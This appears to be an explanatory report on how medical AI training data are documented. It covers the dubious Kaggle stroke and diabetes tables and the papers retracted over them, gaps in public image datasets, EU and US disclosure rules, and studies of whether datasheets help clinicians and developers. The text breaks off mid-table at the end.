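*Scientific Reports* has since retracted another paper on explainable stroke prediction, whose authors had promised to improve "transparency and interpretability". According to the *Retraction Note* for El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues (2026), they could not provide further information about the provenance or accuracy of the stroke data.

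### From the website to the clinic

Gibson and colleagues found evidence of clinical use for three of the 125 models, and found that a medical device patent cited one model. Retraction Watch reports that the patent belongs to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California. It also reports that one article said a hospital in Indonesia would use the model, another said the model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third said its authors were deploying the model in a local heart clinic.

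These are the authors' own statements, and the first is only a plan. They don't show how many patients the models affected or whether any were harmed. The Medical Republic adds that developers had built another 11 models into tools for computers or phones, and that two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when it published its article. An online calculator may be more concerning than a planned hospital trial, because anyone can use it and nobody keeps a record of the decisions that follow.

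Eighty-six review articles cited the models. Barnett calls this a "laundering effect", because few readers of a review check where the data came from. Reviews can also make the evidence look larger than it is. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* (2024), a systematic review, lists a data source for 16 studies, ten of which used data from Kaggle. If all ten had used the same stroke table, together they would have included only its 249 strokes, not 2,490, and any fault in the table would have affected all ten results.

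Diabetes research also relies heavily on a few tables. According to a figure cited in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026), 71% of diabetes prediction studies from 2018 to 2023 trained models on the Pima data. The description of those data is wrong about missing values, but it identifies who collected the data, where and from whom. Readers can therefore work out that a model trained on the data may not suit men, or women from other populations, whereas users of the Kaggle diabetes table can't make that judgement.

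### Retractions so far

According to QUT, journals had retracted seven of the articles by 10 July 2026, leaving 118 in the literature. Gibson and Barnett want a formal warning on every article that used the tables, and the online tools taken down until someone confirms the provenance of the data.

Many of the authors object. When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns about one paper on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, its corresponding author cited 25 other articles that had used the same data and argued that this made the table "a commonly accepted resource". But frequent use is not evidence that data are genuine, since the other research teams had no more information about the origin than he did. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper on 13 April, and the *Retraction Note* for Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) records that all five authors disagreed.

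Authors reacted similarly to two later retractions. Both authors named in the *Retraction Note* for Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) disagreed with the retraction. The *Retraction Note* for Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues (2026), whose paper had used both tables, reports that one author disagreed and six did not reply. Only two of the 19 authors in these four cases agreed with the retraction.

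The authors would have a stronger case if their papers had only compared algorithms. A simulated table can be adequate for showing how a statistical method works, and *Separation-like irregularity* used the stroke table mainly to illustrate a sample-size calculation. But Hassan and colleagues set out to identify "key risk factors for stroke", which requires data from real patients.

Retractions are also slower than new publications. *Assessing the Impact of Data Source Heterogeneity* (Shaabeth and Lafta, 2026) appeared on 30 June, after all four of these retractions, and used the stroke table again.

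### Kaggle's reply

A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that Kaggle relies on its users to report where their data came from. The spokesperson called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" and said the datasets were meant for benchmarking and development rather than as primary evidence for medical decisions. Kaggle did not remove the two tables because they did not break its terms of service. When Gibson complained earlier, a representative told him that Kaggle was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data, but that it was unclear what response he wanted.

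Kaggle is right that artificial patients have legitimate uses, but that defence only holds if users can tell that the patients are artificial. The documentation of these two tables doesn't make clear whether they are. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician who helped to develop the reporting guidelines, accepts that repositories can't control how people use data and recommends that they improve the documentation instead. A compulsory field with the options "real", "simulated" and "unknown" would be easy to add. Some people would fill it in dishonestly, but a researcher who used a table marked "unknown" to advise doctors could no longer claim to have assumed that it was real.

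Kaggle also awards rankings and badges to users who upload popular datasets, and Barnett thinks they may list these on their CVs. The usability score that Chicco and colleagues criticised gives uploaders little reason to document where the data came from.

### What public image collections leave out

Datasets from real patients often lack basic information too. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (2022), by Wen, Khan and colleagues, identified 21 open datasets containing 106,950 images. Only 14 reported a country of origin. Age and sex were available for about three-quarters of the images, but skin type for only about 2% and ethnicity for about 1%.

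Skin type is missing for 98% of the images, so nobody can use these labels to check whether a model works on dark skin, or even to count the patients with dark skin in the training set. This helps explain why Daneshjou and colleagues had to assemble new photographs to measure the gap. An auditor can estimate skin colour from the image, but lighting and camera settings affect the estimate.

Collections of eye images have similar gaps. *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) covered 94 open datasets with more than 500,000 images. Few of them reported patients' age, sex or ethnicity, even as totals for the whole dataset.

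*Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets* (Alderman et al., 2024) reviewed 192 datasets and found that 48% documented the patients' country and 43% their age. Fewer than a quarter reported sex, gender, race or ethnicity. Many datasets reused images from earlier ones without making the source traceable, and some included old chest X-rays of children without documenting this. Developers would have needed to know which X-rays were of children to notice that a model could separate patients with COVID-19 from those without it by recognising adult chests.

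The skin and COVID-19 percentages aren't directly comparable. The skin figures for age, sex, skin type and ethnicity are percentages of images, while the COVID-19 figures are percentages of datasets. One large, well-documented collection can therefore raise the skin figures considerably but hardly change the COVID-19 figures. Demographic details such as ethnicity may be missing because the hospital never recorded them or because the curators removed them to protect privacy, and only in the second case could someone restore them.

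### Copies that lose their descriptions

A good description of a dataset can be lost when someone copies the data to another website. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) examined where 30 of the most cited datasets were originally stored and what happened to copies on Kaggle and Hugging Face. Ten of the datasets were from medical imaging, ten from general image recognition and ten from language processing.

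The original release of a medical dataset might include the images, the diagnoses, a code for each patient, the patient's sex and a licence. Copies on the two platforms often contain only the images and the diagnoses, because a developer needs nothing else to train a model. The researchers also found duplicates, vague licences and missing permanent identifiers.

Once a dataset loses its patient codes, developers can no longer split the data by patient, which the audit by Bui and colleagues showed to be necessary. Losing the name of the hospital or scanner also makes it harder to check for shortcuts.

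Documentation at the original source varies too. Of the hosting sites that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues discuss, only PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC databases, consistently collects detailed documentation. Hugging Face provides a template for describing datasets but doesn't require anyone to complete it. Corrections are often informal. The website for LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung scans, marks errors and updated labels in red type, which someone who downloaded a copy elsewhere wouldn't see.

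Poor documentation is common across machine learning. Eight of the ten general image datasets had no specified licence, and most of the general image and language datasets were on the websites of their authors or universities, which may not last. Some medical datasets were better, including the skin image collection HAM10000, which has a permanent identifier. But poor documentation does more harm in medicine, because a developer usually can't tell a patient's age or sex by looking at a scan.

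The study covered only ten medical datasets, too few to show how common each fault is. The researchers chose them from the most cited entries on one website, and some collections they had expected to find were not among them. Obscure datasets could well be worse, since fewer people have had a reason to ask questions about them.

### Researchers who admit the gaps

Some researchers acknowledge that their data is poorly documented. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* (2026) reports that the researchers couldn't confirm whether the 1,000 patients in their public dataset were real, partly artificial or entirely artificial. They treat the dataset as a test of methods. Every record combines markers for sickle-cell disease, cystic fibrosis and cancer, which gives reason to doubt that the data is real, because few patients would have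 had all of these tests.

*Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* (2026) uses a public collection of X-rays that has no codes to show which images come from the same patient. The researchers removed duplicate files but warn that different X-rays of the same person could still be in both the training and test sets. They call this "a fundamental threat" to their results. The collection's documentation says that a consultant surgeon verified the labels but gives too little detail about how.

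Such admissions are better than describing an invented clinic in Bangladesh, because they let readers give the results less weight. But they don't make the results more reliable, and readers who see only the abstract may miss them.

### When users ignore what the data are

Better documentation helps only if people read it. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) describes finding that three papers had reused one of her open datasets to test models that were supposed to detect deception from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The dataset contains no EEG, which a careful reader or reviewer could have discovered by opening the files. After Wolsink commented on the problem publicly, a decision to retract came within three days, much faster than for most of the Kaggle papers. She had an advantage over Gibson because she had collected the data and could say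 with authority what was in them.

Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) reports that a journal happened to ask the psychologist Dorothy Bishop to review a paper that used brain scans she had published four years earlier. She recognised the scans from the abstract, but another reviewer might not have. Nobody can check the Kaggle tables this way, because nobody knows who collected the data.

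### NHANES and the limits of documentation

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is one of the best-documented health datasets. Its staff interview and examine thousands of people and publish the wording of the questions, the laboratory methods and a codebook for the variables. Researchers have nevertheless used it to write many poor papers.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, published in *PLOS Biology*, Spick and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers from the previous decade that each linked a single factor in NHANES to a single health condition. An average of four such papers a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared between 1 January and 9 October 2024. The researchers suspect that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made research papers) contributed to the increase.

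The main problem is how researchers chose and tested their questions. When researchers test many factors, some will look significant by chance, and if each of these becomes a separate paper, readers don't see the tests that found nothing. Spick and colleagues corrected the results of 28 papers on depression for multiple testing, and only 13 of the associations remained significant. Many papers in the wider set also used only some of the available survey years without giving a good reason, which could let researchers keep the years that produced the result they wanted.

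Good documentation may have made these papers easier to produce, because software can combine well-labelled columns without anyone having to understand them. But it also helped expose the problem, because NHANES documents which years of data exist, so Spick and colleagues could tell that researchers had left some out. Nobody can tell whether anything is missing from the Kaggle tables.

A dataset description can establish that the patients are real and explain what each measurement means, but it can't show how many analyses a later user tried. To show that, researchers would have to publish their analysis plan before they start, as Gibson also recommends in The Medical Republic. This safeguard is imperfect for public data like NHANES, because anyone can run the analysis first and register the plan afterwards.

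## What must developers disclose about training data by law?

By law, developers of medical AI must disclose information about training data mostly to regulators, not to the hospitals that buy the models or the doctors who use them. The most detailed European rules won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. The main US rule that requires vendors to describe training data to clinical users ends on 28 December 2026.

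| Rule | Who discloses | To whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers | Regulators and independent assessors; buyers get less | Applies to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models such as large language models | The public | Applies since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
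| European Health Data Space | Organisations that hold health data | The public, through a catalogue | In force, but most of these duties start on 26 March 2029 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Device makers | The FDA, with a summary for the public | Draft, not binding |
| US "source attributes" | Vendors of certified record systems | Users of the software | In force until 28 December 2026 |
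| California's training-data act | Developers of generative AI for the public | The public | In effect since 1 January 2026 |

### What European regulators will see

The EU's AI Act counts an AI medical device as high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale. This category includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so it would almost certainly include a sepsis model. Article 10 requires the training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for likely biases and gaps, and consider the setting in which hospitals will use the system.

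Annex IV, which lists the documents developers must prepare, uses the word "datasheets". Developers must describe the data's origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the data were selected, labelled and cleaned. Regulators and assessors can read this documentation but must protect any trade secrets in it. Regulators can also demand access to the datasets themselves.

Hospitals receive instructions for use but have no right to the file. The instructions must include relevant information about the training data only "when appropriate". A hospital might therefore get a table of patients' ages or nothing about the data, depending on how developers and regulators interpret that phrase.

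The EU has postponed these duties. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Stand-alone systems include emergency triage software, and National Law Review lists medical devices among the regulated products. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for devices.

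Many existing devices may never need the new documents, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless the developer changes their design significantly. A hospital could buy a sepsis model in July 2028 and use it for years without anyone writing the description that Annex IV requires. The EU's existing medical device rules require evidence of safety and performance but don't list what developers must record about training data.

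Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could make the data easier to check, because developers can't tell whether a model fails for an ethnic minority if they aren't allowed to use patients' ethnicity in the test.

### Public summaries for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, anyone who releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's template requires developers to list the main public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and to state whether they used customers' data or artificial data. Developers often need to describe private datasets only in general terms. They report data sizes in broad ranges, and the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

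Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. The public summary might show that the developer collected text from medical journals, but it would not show how many patients the text described, how old they were or whether any had sepsis. The summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, and a list of websites is more useful to them than details about patients.

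### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that will let researchers and companies apply to reuse health records, including to train AI. Hospitals, registries and other data holders must describe their datasets for a public catalogue, so the disclosure comes before the model exists. Each description covers the data's source, scope, main characteristics and conditions for access, and data holders must check it at least once a year.

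The regulation also creates a data quality and utility label. This is compulsory for datasets that holders collected with public funding and optional for others. It covers:

- documentation, such as a data dictionary and the source of the data
- technical quality, including completeness and accuracy
- how the holder manages quality and looks for bias
- the period and population covered and, where relevant, how representative the patients are
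- how long it takes to add new data and to provide access
- changes such as merging the data with another dataset

A developer could use the label to compare two sepsis datasets before applying for either. Most of these duties start in March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, such as genetic data, start in 2031. Even then, the label describes the dataset, and the regulation doesn't require developers to pass it on to the hospitals that buy the finished model.

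### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI devices before companies can sell them. On 6 January 2025, the agency released draft guidance on what an application should contain (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The draft is 67 pages long (Al-Faruque, 2025) and asks device makers to describe the training and test data, including where they came from, how many patients they cover, who those patients were and how experts determined the correct answers. It also suggests a model card, a short public description of the model and its data.

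None of this is binding, and a final version wouldn't be either. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's statement in a related document that guidance does not "establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its agenda, which is for lower-priority topics. Companies still have good reason to follow the guidance, because the FDA can ask for missing information before it authorises a device. The public sees only a summary of the application.

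### The rise and removal of source attributes

Another US rule has applied to predictive tools in health record software for almost two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies this software, issued the rule. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that over 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors rely on certified systems.

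Vendors had to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as who funded it, its intended use and how well it performed. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Four of the attributes in the regulation concerned the training data:

1. the criteria for including and excluding patients
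2. whether the tool used attributes such as race, sex or age as inputs
3. how well the data represented different demographic groups
4. how relevant the data were to the setting in which staff would use the tool

For a sepsis model, the first could have revealed that the developers left out the maternity ward. The rule covered only tools that the record-system vendor supplied, so a hospital that bought its model from another company couldn't rely on the rule.

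ONC has now abolished the requirement. It proposed this in December 2025 and, according to Reed Smith, cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Vendors will also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools as a condition of certification, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

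ONC scaled back other parts of its plan. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC's summary of the proposal, lists 34 of the 60 certification criteria for removal. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) counts 14 removals in the final version. ONC still removed the source attributes, although *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing them.

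The office's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Less than two years earlier, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had urged doctors to say to their vendors, "show me the source attributes!"

Low use of the descriptions at the bedside is a weak argument for removing them. A doctor on a night shift has little time to read about inclusion criteria, and the hospital should have settled whether they were suitable before it started using the tool. Nonalgorithmic notes that some commenters made this point, saying that the people who need the descriptions are the teams that buy, approve and monitor the software. Opponents of removal would have a stronger case if they could show how often those teams used the descriptions,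 or that a hospital had rejected a bad tool because of one.

Relying on the FDA also leaves a gap, because many decision-support tools in record systems are not subject to its review.

### California's exception for hospital staff

California's act requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, when the data were collected, any cleaning, and whether the data include personal information or synthetic records. The act applies to systems released since the start of 2022.

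The act does little to help hospitals. It covers only generative AI, so it doesn't apply to a model that only predicts a risk. It also covers only systems made for "members of the public", which it defines to exclude a hospital's medical staff. A company therefore has to publish a summary for a chatbot it sells to patients, but not for one used only by hospital doctors. Even when a summary is required, it doesn't have to include patients' age, sex or ethnicity.

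### What authorised devices publish

Companies that sell AI devices in the US usually have to make a summary of their application public. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the summaries of 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 59 devices didn't give the number of patients or images in the evaluation. Only 17 reported that the company had considered performance in demographic subgroups.

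Later reviews found little improvement. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale et al., 2024) covered 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% didn't report their age.

Those figures mostly describe the patients companies tested their devices on, not the patients in the training data. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) looked at training and test data separately in the summaries of 1,012 devices. Fewer than a tenth of the summaries gave the source of the training data, and fewer than a tenth gave its size. About a quarter gave this information for the test data, and about a quarter reported any demographics. The summaries averaged 3.3 of 17 possible points for transparency.

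*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 certified European radiology products. The median score was 29.1% of the possible points, and missing information about training data was one of the main gaps. A sample of 14 products is too small to show much about the whole market.

All of these studies counted only what companies published. The FDA may have received much more in confidence, so somebody may have checked the data even where the summary is blank, but a hospital has to take that on trust.

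### Secrecy and cost against fit

Developers object to disclosure partly because good clinical data are expensive and hard to replace. A competitor who knew which hospitals supplied the records, and how the developer selected and cleaned them, could try to build the same dataset. xAI, which develops the Grok language models, sued California over the state's act in December 2025, arguing that the required summaries would reveal trade secrets.

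The other objection is cost. ONC expects its deregulatory rule to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but this figure covers all the changes, including the 14 abolished criteria, so it doesn't show what the source attributes cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system vendors, welcomed several of the changes without mentioning source attributes. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed those demands.

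A hospital wants to know whether the model suits its patients. Suppose only 2% of the patients in a sepsis model's training data were over 80, compared with 30% of patients at a hospital that wants to buy the model. Older patients with sepsis are more likely to have no fever, so the model might miss many of them. The hospital could see this risk in a table of the training patients' ages before it signed a contract. Testing the model on the hospital's own records would give better evidence, but a small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to do this well.

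The two sides often argue about different facts. Disclosing patients' ages, the number of hospitals, the years covered and the definition of sepsis would help a buyer a great deal and a competitor very little. Hospital names and the exact data-cleaning steps are more sensitive, but regulators can check those in confidence. Cost is a weak argument against disclosing simple counts, which any careful developer will have made before training. It is a stronger argument against checking labels, which takes many hours of doctors' time.

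US hospitals also have a legal reason to want this information. The federal nondiscrimination rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use attributes such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. ONC had presented the source attributes as a way to help them do this. From 28 December, hospitals will still have this duty but will no longer be guaranteed the information.

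Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. This could work for a large hospital group, but a rural clinic has much less power to insist. If every buyer negotiates its own list, vendors may also end up doing more paperwork than under a single federal rule.

### How the rules compare with a datasheet

The table compares four of the rules with the answers a full datasheet would contain. "Partly" means the rule requires something related but less specific.

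| A datasheet would describe | AI Act file | Health Data Space label | US source attributes | California summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records came from | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Which patients the curators left out | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Patients' age, sex and ethnicity | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| How much is missing | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Why it is missing | No | No | No | No |
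| How people chose the labels | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| How often the labels are wrong | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| How the curators cleaned the data | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| **Who can read it** | Regulators and assessors | Anyone | Users of the software | Anyone |

The AI Act file is the most like a datasheet, but hospitals can't demand to see it. The source attributes reached the right readers and described the patients well, but a vendor could supply all 31 attributes without mentioning that most patients had no lactate result.

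The most informative line about the sepsis dataset described earlier was that doctors had confirmed only 150 of 200 positive labels. None of the four rules clearly requires a developer to tell a buyer this. Under the AI Act, the developer would have to record that it used billing codes to define sepsis, and a regulator could ask how accurate the codes were. A developer who had never checked could truthfully answer that the error rate was unknown, and the regulator would then have to decide whether the data were good enough.

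No disclosure rule can recover facts that nobody recorded. For example, a company that trained a device on the Kaggle stroke table couldn't state where the patients came from. The AI Act could still help, because a developer who can't document the origin of its data would have trouble getting the device approved.

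## Do data explanations help clinicians and developers?

A description of a model's training data can help readers understand the data better, help them adjust how much they trust the model, help developers build a better model, and improve patient care. These four benefits are easy to confuse, and a hospital could receive a full description without doing anything differently.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a doctor who learns that hardly any of a sepsis model's training patients were over 80 understands the data better and may trust the model less for old patients. But the model hasn't changed, so patients benefit only if the doctor examines the older ones more carefully or the developers retrain the model. More trust isn't a benefit in itself, because a good explanation should raise trust when the model's data are suitable and lower it when they aren't.

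### Do datasheets help engineers notice problems?

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) ran an experiment in which 23 people who work with machine learning had to plan a system for a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs as sample training data and had about 25 minutes to explore them while thinking aloud. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet.

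Seven of these 11 raised an ethical problem unprompted, such as biased data or a lack of consent, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. This is weak evidence, because a gap at least this large would appear in about one in five such experiments even if datasheets had no effect. Five with a datasheet and four without one raised biased training data specifically. The datasheet stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, so the experiment can't show what happens when curators have overlooked a fault.

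The recordings are more informative than the counts. One participant dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant, then read that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs, and said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". The four participants who considered looking for a different dataset all had a datasheet.

Ten of the 11 participants given the datasheet opened it without encouragement. This is better evidence of use than the Healthsheet interviews, in which experts said they would use one. Three participants exclaimed at the datasheet's length and left it, but came back when they had questions about the data. The participant who never opened it was the only one of the 23 in the study who named no ethical problem, even when Boyd asked directly.

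All 12 participants without a datasheet named a problem by the end of the interview, five only after being asked directly. So for problems that engineers already know about, asking might work almost as well as a document. The experiment took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was on many people's minds. Asking about ethics would be much less likely to reveal that a hospital had assigned its diagnosis codes after discharge.

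### Why engineers leave things out

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022) reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, who also answered questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*. The study found that existing documentation was mostly improvised and short-sighted. Participants often had trouble deciding what users of their datasets needed most and supplying the information a newcomer would need.

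This is a different obstacle from a lack of time or credit. Someone who has worked with a hospital's records for years may find it too obvious to mention that doctors there order lactate tests only when they suspect sepsis. More time might not help that person notice the omission. Having someone from another hospital read the draft and ask questions would probably be more useful.

### Does trust follow the quality of the data?

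In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik (2020) selected the datasheet questions that seemed most relevant to ordinary users and presented the answers on a web page. He then tested these explanations on 27 people. Nine counted as experts, though one course in machine learning was enough to qualify. Eight others had a background in computing or engineering, and the remaining ten had neither.

Each participant read about four automated systems and the data behind them. Two systems, one for bail decisions and one for recognising facial expressions, had data with obvious faults, such as small samples and unbalanced groups. The other two, for university admissions and for recognising speakers, had relatively balanced data.

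| Median rating | Scale | Balanced data | Flawed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6 to 42 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4 to 28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the right direction, but trust didn't change much. Even when the data had obvious faults, the median stayed above 24, the middle of the trust scale. The flawed data always belonged to the same two systems, so some participants may have disliked the idea of software that influences bail, whatever its training data. Anik could have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the system by swapping the good and bad data between systems for half of the participants.

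Expertise made no significant difference to the ratings, but with only eight to ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. In the interviews, four of the nine experts expected people without training to find the explanations difficult, though the people without training mostly reported that they were easy. The questionnaire asked for opinions, so it doesn't show whether readers interpreted the data correctly.

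Six participants thought the explanations were not enough to judge a system's fairness. Three of them were experts who wanted to know how the system reached its decisions, which a description of the data can't show.

Five participants trusted the systems more simply because they were given an explanation. This is worrying because the researchers who supplied invented origins for the Kaggle stroke table would have earned the same trust. The other 22 said their trust depended on the explanation's content. Two-thirds of all participants found the demographic information most influential, which suggests that readers may pay less attention to faults that don't appear in a chart of age, sex or ethnicity.

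### Showing a patient among other patients

A research team at KU Leuven in Belgium has run several studies of diabetes prediction with healthcare workers. The earliest of the three covered here, *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023), describes a dashboard that showed a patient's predicted risk with several explanations. One display compared the patient's measurements with those of all other patients and with recommended ranges. Another ranked the factors that contributed most to the prediction, and a third suggested changes that would lower the risk.

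The researchers interviewed 11 healthcare workers about a first version, then tested an improved one online with 45 healthcare workers and 51 people with diabetes. Of the healthcare workers, 91% correctly answered questions about a patient's current risk, 96% could explain why a risk was high or low, and all could suggest suitable actions. Only 73% correctly compared a patient with the recommended values and with other patients, although the data display should have been most useful for that task. The nine who answered wrongly had looked up other patients' records one at a time instead of using the data display.

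The participants liked the data display best. Among the healthcare workers, 78% rated it "always useful", compared with 67% for the ranking of risk factors and 60% for the suggestions. But everyone saw all the displays, so the correct answers can't be credited to any one of them.

This display also differs greatly from a datasheet. It marked unhealthy values in red, and most participants justified their answers by comparing a patient's values with the recommended ranges. They could do that without learning which patients were missing from the training data or how the developers had defined diabetes. The study supports showing clinicians a patient's values in context, but it provides little evidence about dataset descriptions.

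### Letting healthcare workers correct the data

In *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), healthcare workers tried to improve a model by changing its training data. The study used the Pima diabetes data partly because they contain many abnormal zeros. Participants could remove features, exclude patients whose values fell outside a chosen range, or accept automatic corrections such as SMOTE. They had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy, which started at 80%.

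The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three dashboards. The data dashboard showed the distribution of each feature, the extreme values and a data quality score. The model dashboard showed the most important features and simple rules that approximated the predictions. The combined dashboard showed all of this information.

With the combined dashboard, 16 of 18 participants (89%) improved the accuracy, and their final accuracy was significantly higher than either other group's. The paper reports that 59.25% of the data group and 40% of the model group also improved it. These figures don't fit the stated group sizes of 25 and 27, but they would if the two percentages were swapped, since 16 of 27 is 59.26% and 10 of 25 is 40%. The difference in accuracy between these two groups wasn't significant, so the experiment doesn't show that data explanations alone work better than model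 explanations alone.

The combined dashboard's advantage may be partly due to uneven dropout. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who didn't complete the tasks or the questions. If each group started with about 31 people, the combined group lost about 13, more than the other two groups together. Its participants also found the work significantly more demanding, so those who were struggling may have been the most likely to give up.

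Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a better model either. Participants could try many changes and keep whichever version scored best on the same test patients, so some of the improvement may have been luck. One change the paper suggests is excluding patients over 80, which might raise the score but would make the model less suitable for old people.

Understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the three groups. Every group received some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations were better than none. Of the 70 participants, 63 were under 30, and all 70 came from the network of one Slovenian university faculty.

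The researchers interviewed another 30 healthcare workers, and 14 said the data explanations helped them understand how the system had changed after they edited the data. One noticed the high number of zeros and suspected that "maybe it's not the patients, but instead, there's something wrong in the system", a possibility that isn't raised in some published analyses of the Pima data.

### Creating patients for groups that are too small

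Healthcare workers may also know whether an artificial patient is plausible. *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 35 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers recruited online. The researchers screened them with a questionnaire but did not check their credentials by hand.

The participants worked with a diabetes model and a dataset of 4,303 patients. A dashboard showed them how well the data represented each group and how accurate the model was for that group. The representation rate is the size of a group divided by the size of the largest group for the same variable. For example, if a dataset has 500 mild, 150 moderate and 250 severe cases, the rate for moderate cases is 150/500, or 0.3.

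Participants had up to 30 minutes to do the following, as often as they liked:

1. Choose the groups that needed more patients and the number to add.
2. Have a pair of neural networks create them. One network generates artificial records, and the other learns to tell them from real ones.
3. Correct or delete implausible records.
4. Add the rest to the training data and retrain the model.

Representation improved for 31 of the 35 participants. Adding artificial patients to a small group raises its representation rate even if the new records are worthless, so accuracy is a better test. Accuracy rose for 24 participants, by an average of 2.1%, and fell for none.

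The researchers compared this with an automated search that maximised representation without clinical knowledge. The search raised accuracy by 0.86%, and they report that the participants' average was 1.3% higher. But if 24 people gained 2.1% and 11 gained nothing, the average gain is about 1.4%, only about 0.6% more than the automated search. The 1.3% probably leaves out the people who gained nothing. The comparison also favours the participants because they could see the accuracy after each attempt and try again, while the automated search aimed only at representation.

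Clinical knowledge may still have helped. The participants who improved the model made about as many edits as the others, but focused more of them on diagnostic measurements, where the artificial records seemed to contain more errors. These records were worst when participants requested many patients from a very small group.

The results cover only the model's overall accuracy, so they don't show whether predictions improved for the under-represented patients, who were the reason for the exercise.

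Correcting records that seem implausible can also remove realistic cases. One participant treated a very low body mass index with very high blood pressure as an error. Such patients exist, and a model trained without them may perform badly on them. After the editing, the data had fewer outliers, but stronger correlations between features lowered the automatic data-quality score. The researchers suggest that the participants had restored real clinical relationships. The participants may also have made the artificial patients more typical than real ones.

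Trust in the system rose by about 7% on average. The increase was clearest among the nine most experienced participants, but the test results imply that trust fell among the 15 least experienced. The study had no comparison group, so the average increase may have come simply from participants spending half an hour improving the system.

### Which benefits have researchers measured?

| Study | Understanding | Trust | Better model | Better care |
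|---|---|---|---|---|
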